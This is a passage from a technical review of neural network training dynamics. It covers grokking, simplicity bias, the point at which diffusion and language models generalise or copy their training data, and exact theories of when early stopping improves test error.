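Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, offer a competing account based on kernel changes. The network first fits the training set with nearly fixed features that suit the task poorly, and later learns features that suit it better. In their model, the target is the square of the input's component along one hidden direction. With D input dimensions, the initial kernel has an eigenvalue of 1/D for linear patterns and 2ε/D² for quadratic ones, where ε sets how strongly the activation function curves.

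For D = 100 and ε = 0.5, the network at first learns linear patterns 100 times as fast as the quadratic ones it needs. If its kernel stayed fixed, it would need on the order of 10,000 examples to generalise, but a network that finds the hidden direction needs closer to 100. Grokking occurs with training sets between these sizes if the network finds that direction late.

Multiplying the network's output by a larger constant, which keeps its features fixed for longer, lengthened the delay as predicted. Reducing the constant removed grokking, even in a transformer trained on modular addition. In some of these runs, the weights grew during training, with no penalty on their size. This contradicts earlier explanations that relied on shrinking weights, including the one in *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022).

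The change can be gradual. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked how easily a flat boundary could separate the classes in a network's last hidden layer. Depending on the task and network, 5–50% of the improvement in this separability on test data came before test accuracy began its late rise. They conclude that networks learn useful features slowly from the start, while the output layer adapts to the training examples faster. Where the figure was near 5%, however, the features may have been nearly fixed early on.

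They also found that a well-known example of grokking on MNIST was largely an artefact. It used 1,000 images and starting weights more than four times the normal size, and training at first made the hidden features worse. Zhou and colleagues' third example has a similar set-up, so it is weak evidence about normal training. For modular arithmetic, the gradual version of Kumar and colleagues' account is currently better supported, because changing the speed of feature learning changes the delay.

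### Whether simple functions are always preferable

Teney and colleagues asked which tasks benefit from ReLU networks' bias toward simple functions. They represented an activation function by about 50 adjustable points and tuned it for accuracy on validation data, retraining the network from new starting weights each time. For image classification, tuning brought little improvement. When they started from ReLU, the tuned function closely resembled GeLU, a smooth variant already widely used.

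The gains were larger when the network had to predict the digit in an image as a single number instead of choosing among ten classes. The images and label information were the same, but the target function was less smooth because digits that look alike, such as 1 and 7, can have values that are far apart. The tuned functions also helped on many of 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the answer abruptly.

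On modular addition, a wave-like activation function let networks generalise about ten times as fast and essentially removed grokking. This supports the view that grokking comes from a mismatch between the network and the task. But some of these networks later overfitted, while ReLU networks that had grokked kept their accuracy.

Even for a single model, the best strength of simplicity bias can depend on the test. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* adjusted the smoothness of CLIP, a family of models trained on images and captions. Versions with a stronger simplicity bias were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images, while versions with a weaker bias were better at resisting images that an attacker had altered to fool that specific model.

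### Alignment between the task and the fast modes

What a network learns fast is useful when the true labels on new data lie mostly in its fast modes. Kumar and colleagues measure this match for a kernel K and labels y by

yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²) = Σᵢ λᵢcᵢ² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ²)

where cᵢ² is the share of the labels' squared length in mode i. The value is high when the labels lie in the modes with the largest eigenvalues. Parity and modular arithmetic score poorly with ordinary networks at the start of training. The score can rise later if the network learns suitable features, or from the outset with a better choice of activation function. Optimisers that equalise learning speeds help or hurt for a related reason, depending on whether the slow directions hold signal or noise.

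Kumar and colleagues calculate the match on test data, which guards against patterns that exist only in the training sample but not against shortcuts that also work on the test data. In Shah and colleagues' images, the digit predicted the label in the test set too, so only images with mismatched digits and photographs could reveal the shortcut. A high overall score can also hide a poor match on rare examples, because they contribute little to the sum.

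## Diffusion and language models: generalising before memorising, 2023–2026

A classifier that fits noise reproduces wrong labels. Generative models produce new images or text, so an experimenter has no labels to corrupt. These models can instead fit the particular examples that happen to be in the training set, and then they copy their training data.

### Why the exact minimiser copies

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. To train one, take a training image x₀, add Gaussian noise z at a chosen strength σ to get x = x₀ + σz, and train a network to predict z from x. The loss is the squared error of this prediction, averaged over images and noise. (Most models also shrink the image slightly as they add noise, but that makes no difference here.)

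Predicting the noise amounts to learning a score function, which gives the direction in which the probability of noisy images rises fastest:

score(x) = −E[z | x]/σ

Generation follows these directions from pure noise towards plausible images.

The training loss averages over the training images, not over all possible images. Suppose each image is a single number, the training set contains only −1 and +1, and the noise has standard deviation σ = 0.1. Given a noisy value x, the best guess at the original is tanh(100x), which is already 0.96 at x = 0.02. A model that follows this guess always generates −1 or +1. If the two training numbers came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the best guess for new data would be x/1.01, and generation would produce values across the whole distribution.

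With real images, the denoiser that exactly minimises the training loss outputs a weighted average of the training images. For a noisy input x at noise level σ, the weight on image xᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²), so at low noise nearly all the weight is on the training image closest to x. A diffusion model that reaches this minimum can therefore only reproduce its training set, whereas a classifier can sometimes fit its labels exactly and still generalise.

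### Good samples first, copies later

In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) measured when diffusion models begin to copy their training images. They trained U-Nets, the standard convolutional networks for diffusion, on between 128 and 32,768 greyscale faces from the CelebA dataset, each 32 by 32 pixels. At intervals during training, they generated 10,000 images and compared their statistics with those of real faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

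For a network with 4 million parameters, image quality stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of the number of training images, n. Copies of training images began to appear at about 300n steps, which is about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images. With that many images, the network produced no copies after 190,000 steps, but 47.2% of its images were copies after 1.62 million. For 32,768 images, 300n is about 9.8 million steps, and the training and test losses were still close after 11 million.

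The time at which the network produces its best images and the time at which it starts copying cross at about 330 training images. With fewer images, copying starts first, so no stopping time gives both quality and originality. Doubling the network's width halved both times, which leaves this threshold roughly unchanged, but Bonnaire and colleagues tested only networks with 1 to 16 million parameters. They expect a large enough dataset to prevent copying altogether, because the network would lack the capacity to memorise it.

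### Is repetition the cause?

Most of these experiments used batches of 512 images. After 300n steps, the network has trained on each image 300n × 512/n = 153,600 times, whatever the value of n. The linear rule could therefore simply mean that a network memorises an image after training on it enough times.

To test whether repetition causes copying, Bonnaire and colleagues computed every step from the whole training set, so that after a given number of steps the network had seen each image equally often, whatever the dataset size. If repetition were the cause, copying would begin at the same step for every dataset size. Instead, the number of steps before copying began still grew in proportion to the dataset size, n. They ran this control on faces with only 128 to 512 images, but found the same with up to 4,096 points from a mixture of two Gaussians.

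Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, independently found that copying time grows in proportion to dataset size and hardly changes when small batches are replaced by the full dataset. But Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, found that copying time was inversely proportional to batch size for batches of 16 to 128 colour photographs, as would be expected if repetition drove copying. The studies differ in optimiser, data and range of batch sizes, and the conflict remains unresolved. The full-batch control shows that repetition cannot be the whole explanation, though it may still matter when batches are small.

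The choice of optimiser seems to matter less. Bonnaire and colleagues trained on faces with stochastic gradient descent and tried Adam, which practitioners mostly use, only on the Gaussian mixture. There, generalisation and copying both began much earlier with Adam, but the time before copying still grew in proportion to n. Marion and Wu have since confirmed the same proportional growth with Adam on CIFAR-10.

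### Why the dataset-specific part is slow

The theory of Bonnaire and colleagues uses a network with fixed random hidden units and trainable output weights. Its training follows the linear equation exactly, so the time to learn each mode is the inverse of its eigenvalue. They calculated the eigenvalues for Gaussian data with d dimensions, n examples and p hidden units, where p is much larger than n and n is much larger than d:

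- About d eigenvalues are large and do not depend on n. While the network learns these modes, the training and test losses fall together.
- About n eigenvalues are much smaller, and the time to learn their modes grows in proportion to n/d. These modes lower the training loss but raise the test loss.
- The remaining modes affect neither loss.

Favero and colleagues give a simpler reason for the factor of n. To copy its training images, a model needs a separate correction around each one that pulls nearby noisy images towards it. Each correction helps with only one image, which makes up 1/n of the training data, so the correction's eigenvalue is proportional to 1/n. All the images contribute to the general pattern, so the model learns it much faster.

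The calculation also links copying to frequency. In the two-number example, the copying function tanh(100x) jumps from −1 to +1 around zero, while the function that generalises is almost a straight line. With real images, the copying function also changes abruptly halfway between two training images, and more sharply at lower noise. For a wide ReLU network with a fixed kernel, the time needed to learn the corrections is at least proportional to n/σ, so halving the noise at least doubles this minimum. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore suggest that the delay in copying comes from spectral bias, which Rahaman and colleagues had shown with sine waves.

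At low noise levels, only one training image could plausibly have produced a given noisy image, so the prediction target is almost exact. Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues point out in *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) that the usual reason for early stopping, to avoid fitting label noise, therefore does not apply. Early stopping helps here because the function that fits the training set exactly is wrong for other images.

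### Overfitting without copying

Latourelle-Vigeant and colleagues also found that a model can overfit long before it copies training examples. They analysed a kernel model of very wide networks, with about as many training examples as dimensions d. The test error is lowest after a training time of order d. Over times that grow as higher powers of d, the training loss falls to almost zero as the model adds a narrow bump around each training example. Away from the bumps, the model loses the correlations it had learned, so its samples get worse. The samples are still not copies, because generation almost never passes close enough to a training example to reach a bump. Copying begins only after a time longer than any power of d.

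The random-features theory of Bonnaire and colleagues tracks the gap between training and test loss, so it predicts when overfitting starts more directly than when copying starts. Their U-Nets also overfitted some time before they copied, but image quality stayed level in between. The kernel model may exaggerate the delay, because it can generate only Gaussian data and because real networks start copying after a practical amount of training.

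Marion and Wu saw quality worsen and then recover during training on CIFAR-10, but not on ImageNet. They suspected that the model was learning coarse structure, which matters most when the noise is strong, before fine detail. But they found no such pattern when they split the loss by noise level, and they left the effect unexplained. They also found that the standard quality scores were nearly the same whether they compared the generated images with the training set or the test set, even when the model was copying, so a good score isn't evidence that the images are original.

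### Influence of the training set before the first copies

Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and generated images from the same starting noise. Until the models began copying their training images, they produced nearly identical images, so both had learned something that did not depend on their training sets.

In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison with 15 models, each trained on 1,024 faces, and found that the training set influenced the images earlier in training. The models' images were most alike well before the test loss reached its minimum, then grew less alike. Some came to resemble training faces, although fewer than 0.1% were copies by the usual definition. Garnier-Brun and colleagues suggest that models first learn coarse features they would learn from any sample,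 then finer features that depend more on the sample but still improve predictions. Stopping at the lowest test loss may therefore be too late if the training images are private.

Larger models show a similar effect. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, measured how much better image generators trained on CIFAR and ImageNet removed noise from training images than from new ones. The gap grew with training time and model size, and was largest at intermediate noise levels. Having learned a particular image helps mainly at these levels, because when the noise is very strong the best guess is close to the average of all images, and when it is very weak the noisy image is already close to the clean one.

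If training stops before a model starts copying its training examples, the model may also have learned only part of the data's structure. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. Learning all the rules of one grammar took about 4,096 strings. A model trained on 16,384 strings produced new valid strings before it copied any, while one trained on 256 produced valid strings only by copying. When the grammar was deeper and there were too few strings, the model learned the lower-level rules, but its output obeyed the highest-level rules only once it began to copy.

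### Simple statistics before complex ones

Diffusion models also learn the general pattern in stages. Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, trained a U-Net on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. They then tested it on real photographs and on artificial images that had the same average brightness at each pixel and correlations between pairs of pixels, but were otherwise random. For about the first 1,000 training steps, the network removed noise equally well from both, so it was using only those averages and correlations. After that it did better on the real photographs, because it had begun to use relationships among three or more pixels.

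*Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) had already reported this order in image classifiers and called it distributional simplicity bias. Bardone and colleagues proved that, in a simplified diffusion model, learning pairwise structure takes a number of examples roughly proportional to the dimension d, while learning certain higher-order structure takes at least about d³. If the two kinds of structure are related, learning the higher-order structure takes only about d examples, because one kind can help the model find the other.

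Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, looked for the same order in language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They tested published snapshots from throughout the training of Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on two kinds of artificial text. In unigram text, each token appears as often as in the training data but in random order. In bigram text, each token depends only on the one before it.

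The models' loss on both kinds of text fell to a first low point between about steps 64 and 256, reaching it sooner on unigram text. The loss then rose until about step 1,000, as expected if the models had begun to rely on longer patterns that the artificial text lacks. It then fell below the first low point, apparently for a different reason. In later snapshots of the largest model, predictions improved through each passage, which suggests that the model was using the passage itself to identify the kind of text. The smaller models' loss eventually rose again.

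Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, extended this to more complex statistics. They trained networks whose depth limits how many tokens can interact, then used them to rewrite a collection of simple children's stories, keeping only relationships among up to 3, 9 or 33 tokens. They trained a standard fill-in-the-missing-word language model on the original stories and tested it on the rewritten versions.

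| Test text | When the loss stopped improving |
|---|---|
| Relationships among up to 3 tokens | After about 10,000 steps |
| Up to 9 tokens | After about 30,000 steps |
| Up to 33 tokens | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

A small model that predicts the next token showed the same order. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that the rewriting may leave traces of the original stories in the simplified versions.

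### How this compares with the frequency order

Belrose and colleagues proved that the frequencies of short token sequences are mathematically the same kind of quantity as the averages and correlations of pixels. The results for text and images are therefore comparable, but neither concerns frequency in the Fourier sense.

For strings of +1s and −1s, the two ideas are nearly the same. Each Fourier pattern is the product of a chosen set of entries, and its frequency is the number of entries in that set. A relationship among many entries, such as parity, therefore has a high frequency.

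Ordinary text has no such natural set of waves. Waves are defined along an ordered scale, and tokens have no natural order. For example, "cat" does not lie between "car" and "cow" in any useful sense. Researchers could number the tokens, but a function that is smooth under one numbering would be jagged under another. Spectral bias also differs from distributional simplicity bias in that it describes the function a network computes rather than the statistics of the data it uses.

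*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) suggests that both orders could come from a preference for patterns that occur often in the training data, if frequent patterns also tend to be smooth and simple. The kernel theory gives a reason to expect this preference, because patterns that many examples share have large eigenvalues. If models have this preference, they should learn a common four-word phrase before a rare two-word one, even though the longer phrase is a more complex statistic. The experiments on artificial text average over common and rare phrases, so they do not test this prediction.

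### When language models memorise specific text

The diffusion results might suggest that language models learn grammar first and recite passages later. For ordinary language models, the evidence is mixed.

Favero and colleagues found that a text diffusion model, which fills in masked characters, also generalises before it memorises. They trained it repeatedly on 64 to 1,024 short passages from Wikipedia. Its predictions for new text improved first, and it began copying the training text after a number of steps proportional to the number of passages.

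The addition experiments in *Reason to Rote* also support this order. By step 4,000, before learning the false sums, the models gave the true answer to almost all of them, although those answers were not in the training data.

Pythia, which learned from mostly natural text, behaved differently. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) tracked passages that Pythia could eventually recite, and found that much of the memorisation took place before step 20,000. Much of it had already happened by around step 10,000, when Pythia's scores on a test of basic English grammar first levelled off, so the model was memorising specific text while it was still learning grammar, or even earlier.

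How memorisation is measured affects this timing. A strict test counts a passage as memorised only when the model reproduces a long stretch of it exactly. Counting correct tokens instead shows memorisation building up much sooner, but this count may include some generalisation, because a model can predict many tokens from general knowledge of the language.

*Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) reports that language models memorised different training samples at different times, and that scores on standard benchmarks improved only after a delay, which was longer for harder material. The paper appears to count a sample as memorised once its training loss has settled at a low level, even if the model cannot recite it. The benchmarks also test more than basic grammar, so the models could still have learned simple general patterns very early.

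Differences in the data may explain some of the disagreement. The diffusion experiments used a fixed set of images or passages, each with roughly equal weight. Large text collections contain licences, famous quotations and other passages that recur many times. In the kernel theory, a passage that appears 1,000 times should have a much larger eigenvalue than one that appears once. A model could then learn the repeated passage as quickly as a general pattern that 1,000 different sentences share.

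## When stopping early improves test error: exact results, 2020–2026

Early stopping doesn't always reduce test error. Zhang and colleagues found that it helped on ImageNet but not on CIFAR-10. For simple models, researchers have since calculated test error as a function of training time, so we can say when stopping early helps and by how much.

### Overtraining is worst when examples and weights are equal in number

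Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, studied a linear network with N weights that learns from P noisy examples. If the weights start at zero, a mode with eigenvalue λ contributes

σ_w² e^(−2λt) + (σ²/λ)(1 − e^(−λt))²

to the test error at time t, where σ_w² is the variance of the true weights and σ² is the variance of the noise. As before, the two terms are the unlearned signal and the learned noise. Modes with small eigenvalues do the most damage, but only late in training.

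The ratio of examples to weights, α = P/N, determines how small the eigenvalues get. In a large network with random inputs, the nonzero eigenvalues lie between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)². The smallest is about 0.17 with twice as many examples as weights, and about 0.09 with half as many. When there are as many examples as weights, the range extends down to zero and long training makes the test error grow without limit.

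When there are fewer examples than weights, a fraction 1 − α of the modes have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Gradient descent never changes the components of the weights along these modes, so noise in the training data doesn't affect them. But these components keep their random starting values, so a large network needs small initial weights to predict well.

For a single mode with eigenvalue λ, the ideal stopping time is ln(1 + Sλ)/λ, where S = σ_w²/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. With S = 5 and equal numbers of examples and weights, the eigenvalues range from 0 to 4, but the ideal times range from 5 down to about 0.8. One stopping time therefore suits all the modes fairly well. In an example with S = 5, Advani and colleagues found that early stopping came within 3% of the error of ridge regression with the best penalty, which no method can beat when the weights, inputs and noise are all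 Gaussian. Early stopping did much worse with large initial weights.

They also simulated networks with a layer of fixed random ReLU units and trainable output weights. The training set had 300 examples from a noisy teacher network with 30 hidden units. Overtraining was worst with about 300 hidden units, as in the linear case, and milder in very large networks. With early stopping, the largest network, with 16,326 units, predicted best, but after very long training, the best network had only about 60 units.

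### When test error falls twice

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep Double Descent* that test error can fall, rise and fall again in a single training run, an effect called epoch-wise double descent. Test error can also fall twice as a model gets larger, with a peak where the model is just large enough to fit the training set. They conjectured that the two effects have the same cause, because longer training lets a network fit more complicated data, much as extra parameters do.

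Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, proposed a different cause. In a linear model, each mode's error falls while the model learns the signal and rises while it learns the noise, which gives a U-shaped curve. If the model learns one mode much faster than another, the sum of their curves can have two minima.

In their example, two features have equally strong signals, each contributing 2.25 to the initial error, but the model learns one about 44 times as fast as the other. The table gives the combined error at three noise levels, excluding the unavoidable noise in new labels.

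| Noise variance in each mode | First minimum | Peak | Second minimum | After full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | – | – | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 3.83 | 3.06 | 4.00 |
| 4 | 3.65 | 5.80 | 5.44 | 8.00 |

In the middle row, the first minimum comes at step 16. The model then fits the noise in the fast mode, and the error peaks at about step 77. Meanwhile, the model is still learning the slow mode, which brings the error down to its second minimum near step 670. With less noise, the slow mode's improvement always outweighs the fast mode's overfitting, so there is only one minimum. With more noise, there are still two minima, but the first is lower.

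*When and how epochwise double descent happens* (2021) reports two noise thresholds in a theoretical model and in deep networks. Double descent occurs only above the lower threshold, and early stopping still works above the higher one. Between the two, someone who stops as soon as the validation error rises may miss a better network later in the run.

Adjusting learning rates can also lower test error. Heckel and Yilmaz proved that their formula for the error is lowest when each feature has its own learning rate, set so that all the curves reach their minima at the same step. In the middle row, speeding up the slow feature by a factor of 44 lowers the best error from 3.06 to 2.12, because the slow feature carries as much signal as the fast one. *When and how epochwise double descent happens* also reports that removing slow features from the input eliminated double descent but made predictions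 worse, so those features must have held useful information.

Heckel and Yilmaz tested their explanation on CIFAR-10 with 20% random label noise. In a five-layer convolutional network, the final layer learned faster than the others. Lowering its learning rate removed the double descent and improved the best test error. In an 18-layer network, they removed the double descent by slowing the later half of the layers. They also found that the variance of the five-layer network's predictions across training sets kept rising during training. In theories of double descent with model size, the variance rises and then falls. This difference is evidence that the two kinds of double descent don't have a common cause. Heckel and Yilmaz had no theory for either network.

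### Overfitting starts later in wider networks

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed networks that learn new features as they train. In their main case, the labels depend on one hidden direction in the input, plus noise. The network has m hidden units, and the number of examples grows in proportion to m times the input dimension. If the output weights start small, training has three phases:

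1. In a time that does not depend on m, the network finds the hidden direction. Training and test error fall together.
2. Until about time m, the training error falls slowly and the test error stays roughly constant.
3. From then on, the network fits the noise. The training error goes to zero, and the test error rises to that of a kernel method with fixed features, as if the network had never found the hidden direction.

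Montanari and Urbani call the last phase "feature unlearning". Stopping early helps in this model, but the stopping time need not be precise because the second phase is long, especially in wide networks. Most of the analysis relies on an approximation from statistical physics. They prove only two simpler results, which agree with the approximation.

Han and colleagues (2025) also followed a shallow network as it learned features from noisy labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová report that in this study, too, fitting the noisy labels eventually made predictions worse.

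### A signal that appears and then disappears

Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, asked when one can detect, in a trained weight matrix, the pattern it is supposed to learn. Their model is linear, and the true weights form a single pattern of strength θ. The eigenvalues of a large matrix of pure noise fill an interval. A strong enough pattern adds an eigenvalue outside that interval, with an eigenvector that points partly in the direction of the pattern. Without such an eigenvalue, this method cannot detect the pattern.

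In the main example, the model learns half of the input directions 100 times as fast as the other half. At time 10, it has learned almost all of the pattern along the fast directions and about 10% along the slow ones. It has picked up about the same amount of noise along both. By the end of training, the noise along the slow directions is ten times as large as along the fast ones.

This gives three regimes, which Coeurdoux and colleagues state as a conjecture supported by their numerical calculations. A weak pattern is never detectable, and a strong one becomes detectable during training and remains so. An intermediate one is detectable only for a limited time, before noise from the slow directions hides it again. The best stopping time, when the eigenvector is most closely aligned with the pattern, falls within this period. If the model learns all directions at the same speed, the intermediate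 regime disappears.

Early stopping can't recover a pattern that is too weak. Here, θ must be at least 1.69 when there are as many examples as input dimensions, and at least about 41 when there are a hundredth as many examples.

The temporary window also appeared when the inputs had a continuous range of speeds and in a two-layer nonlinear network, where the pattern emerged and vanished in both layers at the same time. In a small attention model, the outlying eigenvalues of one weight matrix were unrelated to the true pattern, so an outlying eigenvalue doesn't prove that a network has learned anything useful. Coeurdoux and colleagues also measured alignment with the pattern and left its exact relation to test error for future work.

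### Deep networks that fit noise without getting worse

In all of these theories, training for too long can make predictions worse. In October 2026, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová reported that large, deep image classifiers often show almost no such effect.

The training set had 2,800 cats and 2,800 dogs from CIFAR-10 with correct labels, and 1,400 automobiles labelled "cat" or "dog" at random. No rule can predict the labels of the automobiles, so a network has to memorise them. The researchers measured the test error on 2,000 new cats and dogs, and the memorisation error, which is the share of training automobiles whose random label the network gets wrong. They compared a network with fixed random filters, a two-layer convolutional network, and deeper convolutional and residual networks. Each came in three sizes, with about 7,000, 70,000 and 700,000 trainable parameters.

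As the theories predict, the test error of the fixed-filter network and the smaller or shallower networks reached a minimum, then rose as the networks memorised the automobiles. The larger, deeper networks reached their lowest test error only after fitting every random label, and it hardly rose afterwards.

The result also held for cross-entropy loss with altered copies of the images, for several optimisers and batch sizes, and for random labels on up to 80% of the training images. More random labels raised the test error, but it still levelled off near its lowest value. Automobiles might be a special case, because a network could learn to treat them separately from cats and dogs, so the researchers also tried putting the random labels on cats and dogs instead. The larger deep networks again did best after fitting all the random labels, although some then got visibly worse.

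Here, fitting the labels means putting every image in its assigned class, which is easier than interpolation. With squared error, the training loss was still positive and slowly falling after 1,500 epochs, so the experiments don't rule out a later rise in test error.

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová hypothesize that large, deep networks with competitive accuracy don't benefit from early stopping in image classification. Other experiments give evidence against such a broad claim. In *Fisher Rank Inflation*, an 18-layer network trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes lost accuracy on clean test images as it fitted corrupted labels, and Dong and colleagues found that ordinary training overfitted with 40% label noise. The results may differ because of the number of classes or the network design, but no experiment has isolated the cause.

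### How a kernel can absorb noise harmlessly

Boncoraglio and Zdeborová analysed a kernel model to find out whether training to interpolation can ever be the best choice with noisy labels. The inputs are random d-dimensional vectors of length √d. The correct label is +1 or −1, depending on which side of a hidden plane the input lies. A fraction ε of the training labels are random, so about ε/2 of all training labels are wrong.

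The kernel compares two inputs through a fixed function h:

k(x, x′) = h(x · x′/d)

When d is large, two different random inputs are almost at right angles, so x · x′/d is close to zero and only the value and slope of h at zero matter. When an input is compared with itself, x · x/d equals 1. Apart from a constant that doesn't affect the results, the kernel matrix of the training set is therefore approximately

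μ₁² C + μ⋆² I, with μ₁² = h′(0) and μ⋆² = h(1) − h(0) − h′(0)

Here C = XXᵀ/d is the matrix for a linear model and I is the identity matrix. The C term links different examples, so the model can apply the rule to new inputs. The I term links each example only to itself, so the model can memorise a random label on one training example with almost no effect on its outputs elsewhere.

Let b = μ⋆²/μ₁². After training for a time τ, measured in units of 1/μ₁², the filter for predictions on new inputs is

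s(1 − e^(−τ(s + b)))/(s + b)

for a direction in which C has eigenvalue s. At the end of training this becomes s/(s + b), the filter of ridge regression with penalty b. The model fits every training label exactly, yet it predicts new labels as if it were a linear model with a ridge penalty.

Whether to stop early then depends on whether this built-in penalty is large enough. In the linear network of Advani and colleagues, the best ridge penalty is the ratio of noise to signal, and the same is true here. The best linear prediction of the labels accounts for a share a² = 2(1 − ε)²/π of their variance. The remaining 1 − a² acts as noise. It includes the random labels, and also the part of the true rule that a linear function can't reproduce. The best penalty is therefore (1 − a²)/a². Stopping early helps exactly when b is smaller than this, which is the same as

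μ₁/μ⋆ > c(ε) = [π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1]^(−1/2)

For ε = 0.1, the signal share a² is about 0.516 and the noise share is 0.484. The threshold c is the square root of their ratio, about 1.03. A kernel with μ₁ = μ⋆ is just below this threshold, so it should train to interpolation. With more than about 11.4% random labels, the same kernel would do better with early stopping. The threshold falls to about 0.83 for ε = 0.2 and 0.44 for ε = 0.5.

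For example, the Gaussian kernel exp(−η(1 − x · x′/d)) is broad when η is small, so that each training example influences distant inputs, and narrow when η is large. With ε = 0.1, the kernel needs early stopping only when η is below about 1.2.

The threshold depends on what the model learns last. At the end of training, the variance that a direction adds to predictions, per unit of useful signal, is proportional to (s + b*)/(s + b), where s is the direction's eigenvalue, b is the penalty and b* is the best penalty. If b is smaller than b*, this ratio is highest for the smallest eigenvalues, whose directions are learned last, so the end of training adds too much noise for the signal it brings. If b is larger than b*, the ratio is lowest for these directions, and the test error keeps falling until the end. The number of examples per dimension and the size of the initial weights affect the test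 error but not the threshold.

The formulas closely matched simulations with the full Gaussian kernel. Gaussian kernels of different widths also showed both kinds of behaviour on photographs of cats, dogs and randomly labelled automobiles.

### Small gains, and why ridge regression does better

Even above the threshold, the gain from early stopping can be tiny. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová mapped this gain for a kernel with μ₁/μ⋆ ≈ 0.73, varying the number of examples and the share of random labels. Early stopping helps this kernel only when more than about 26% of the labels are random, and the contours on their map mark gains of 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points.

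Early stopping can help other kernels much more. As μ⋆ approaches zero, the built-in penalty disappears and the model becomes the linear model. Training to the end then gives a classifier no better than chance when the numbers of examples and dimensions are equal. Advani and colleagues found the worst overtraining at this same point, for the same reason.

Whenever early stopping helps in this model, a well-chosen ridge penalty helps more. When ε = 0.1 and μ₁/μ⋆ = 2, the built-in penalty is 0.25, but the best one is about 0.94. An explicit penalty of 0.69 (in units of μ₁²) makes up the difference exactly in every direction. Early stopping multiplies the final filter by 1 − e^(−τ(s + b)), and no value of τ makes the result match the ideal filter at every eigenvalue, even after rescaling. In the plotted example, stopping at the best time brings the error very close to the ideal when the weights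 start at zero, and less close when they start at random values.

A kernel exactly at the threshold has the right built-in penalty. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová proved that, when trained to interpolation, this kernel has the lowest test error that any kernel in the family can reach at any stopping time. A kernel below the threshold also improves until the end of training, so stopping early doesn't help it, but it ends with a higher error because its penalty is too strong.

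At the threshold, the model predicts at least as well at the end of training as at any earlier step. This result is stronger than benign overfitting, which concerns only how well a model predicts at the end of training. A model that overfits benignly might still have predicted slightly better at an earlier step.

### What the kernel theory leaves out

The kernel theory assumes that the hidden rule has no preferred relation to the directions in which the inputs vary most. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová kept this assumption when they extended the threshold to inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. Real images appear to violate it, since Arora and colleagues found that the true labels lie mainly along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the situation that anisotropic information retrieval describes. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová note that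 alignment between the rule and the high-variance directions could move the threshold.

The theory also keeps the kernel fixed, while deep networks change theirs as they learn features. Montanari and Urbani's analysis allows features to change, but it covers only two-layer networks and predicts that they get worse late in training, as the two-layer convolutional network did. The kernel result shows that deeper networks could, in principle, fit random labels without harm. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová did not establish that deep networks learn anything like the kernel at the threshold, or how depth, size and feature learning might produce one.
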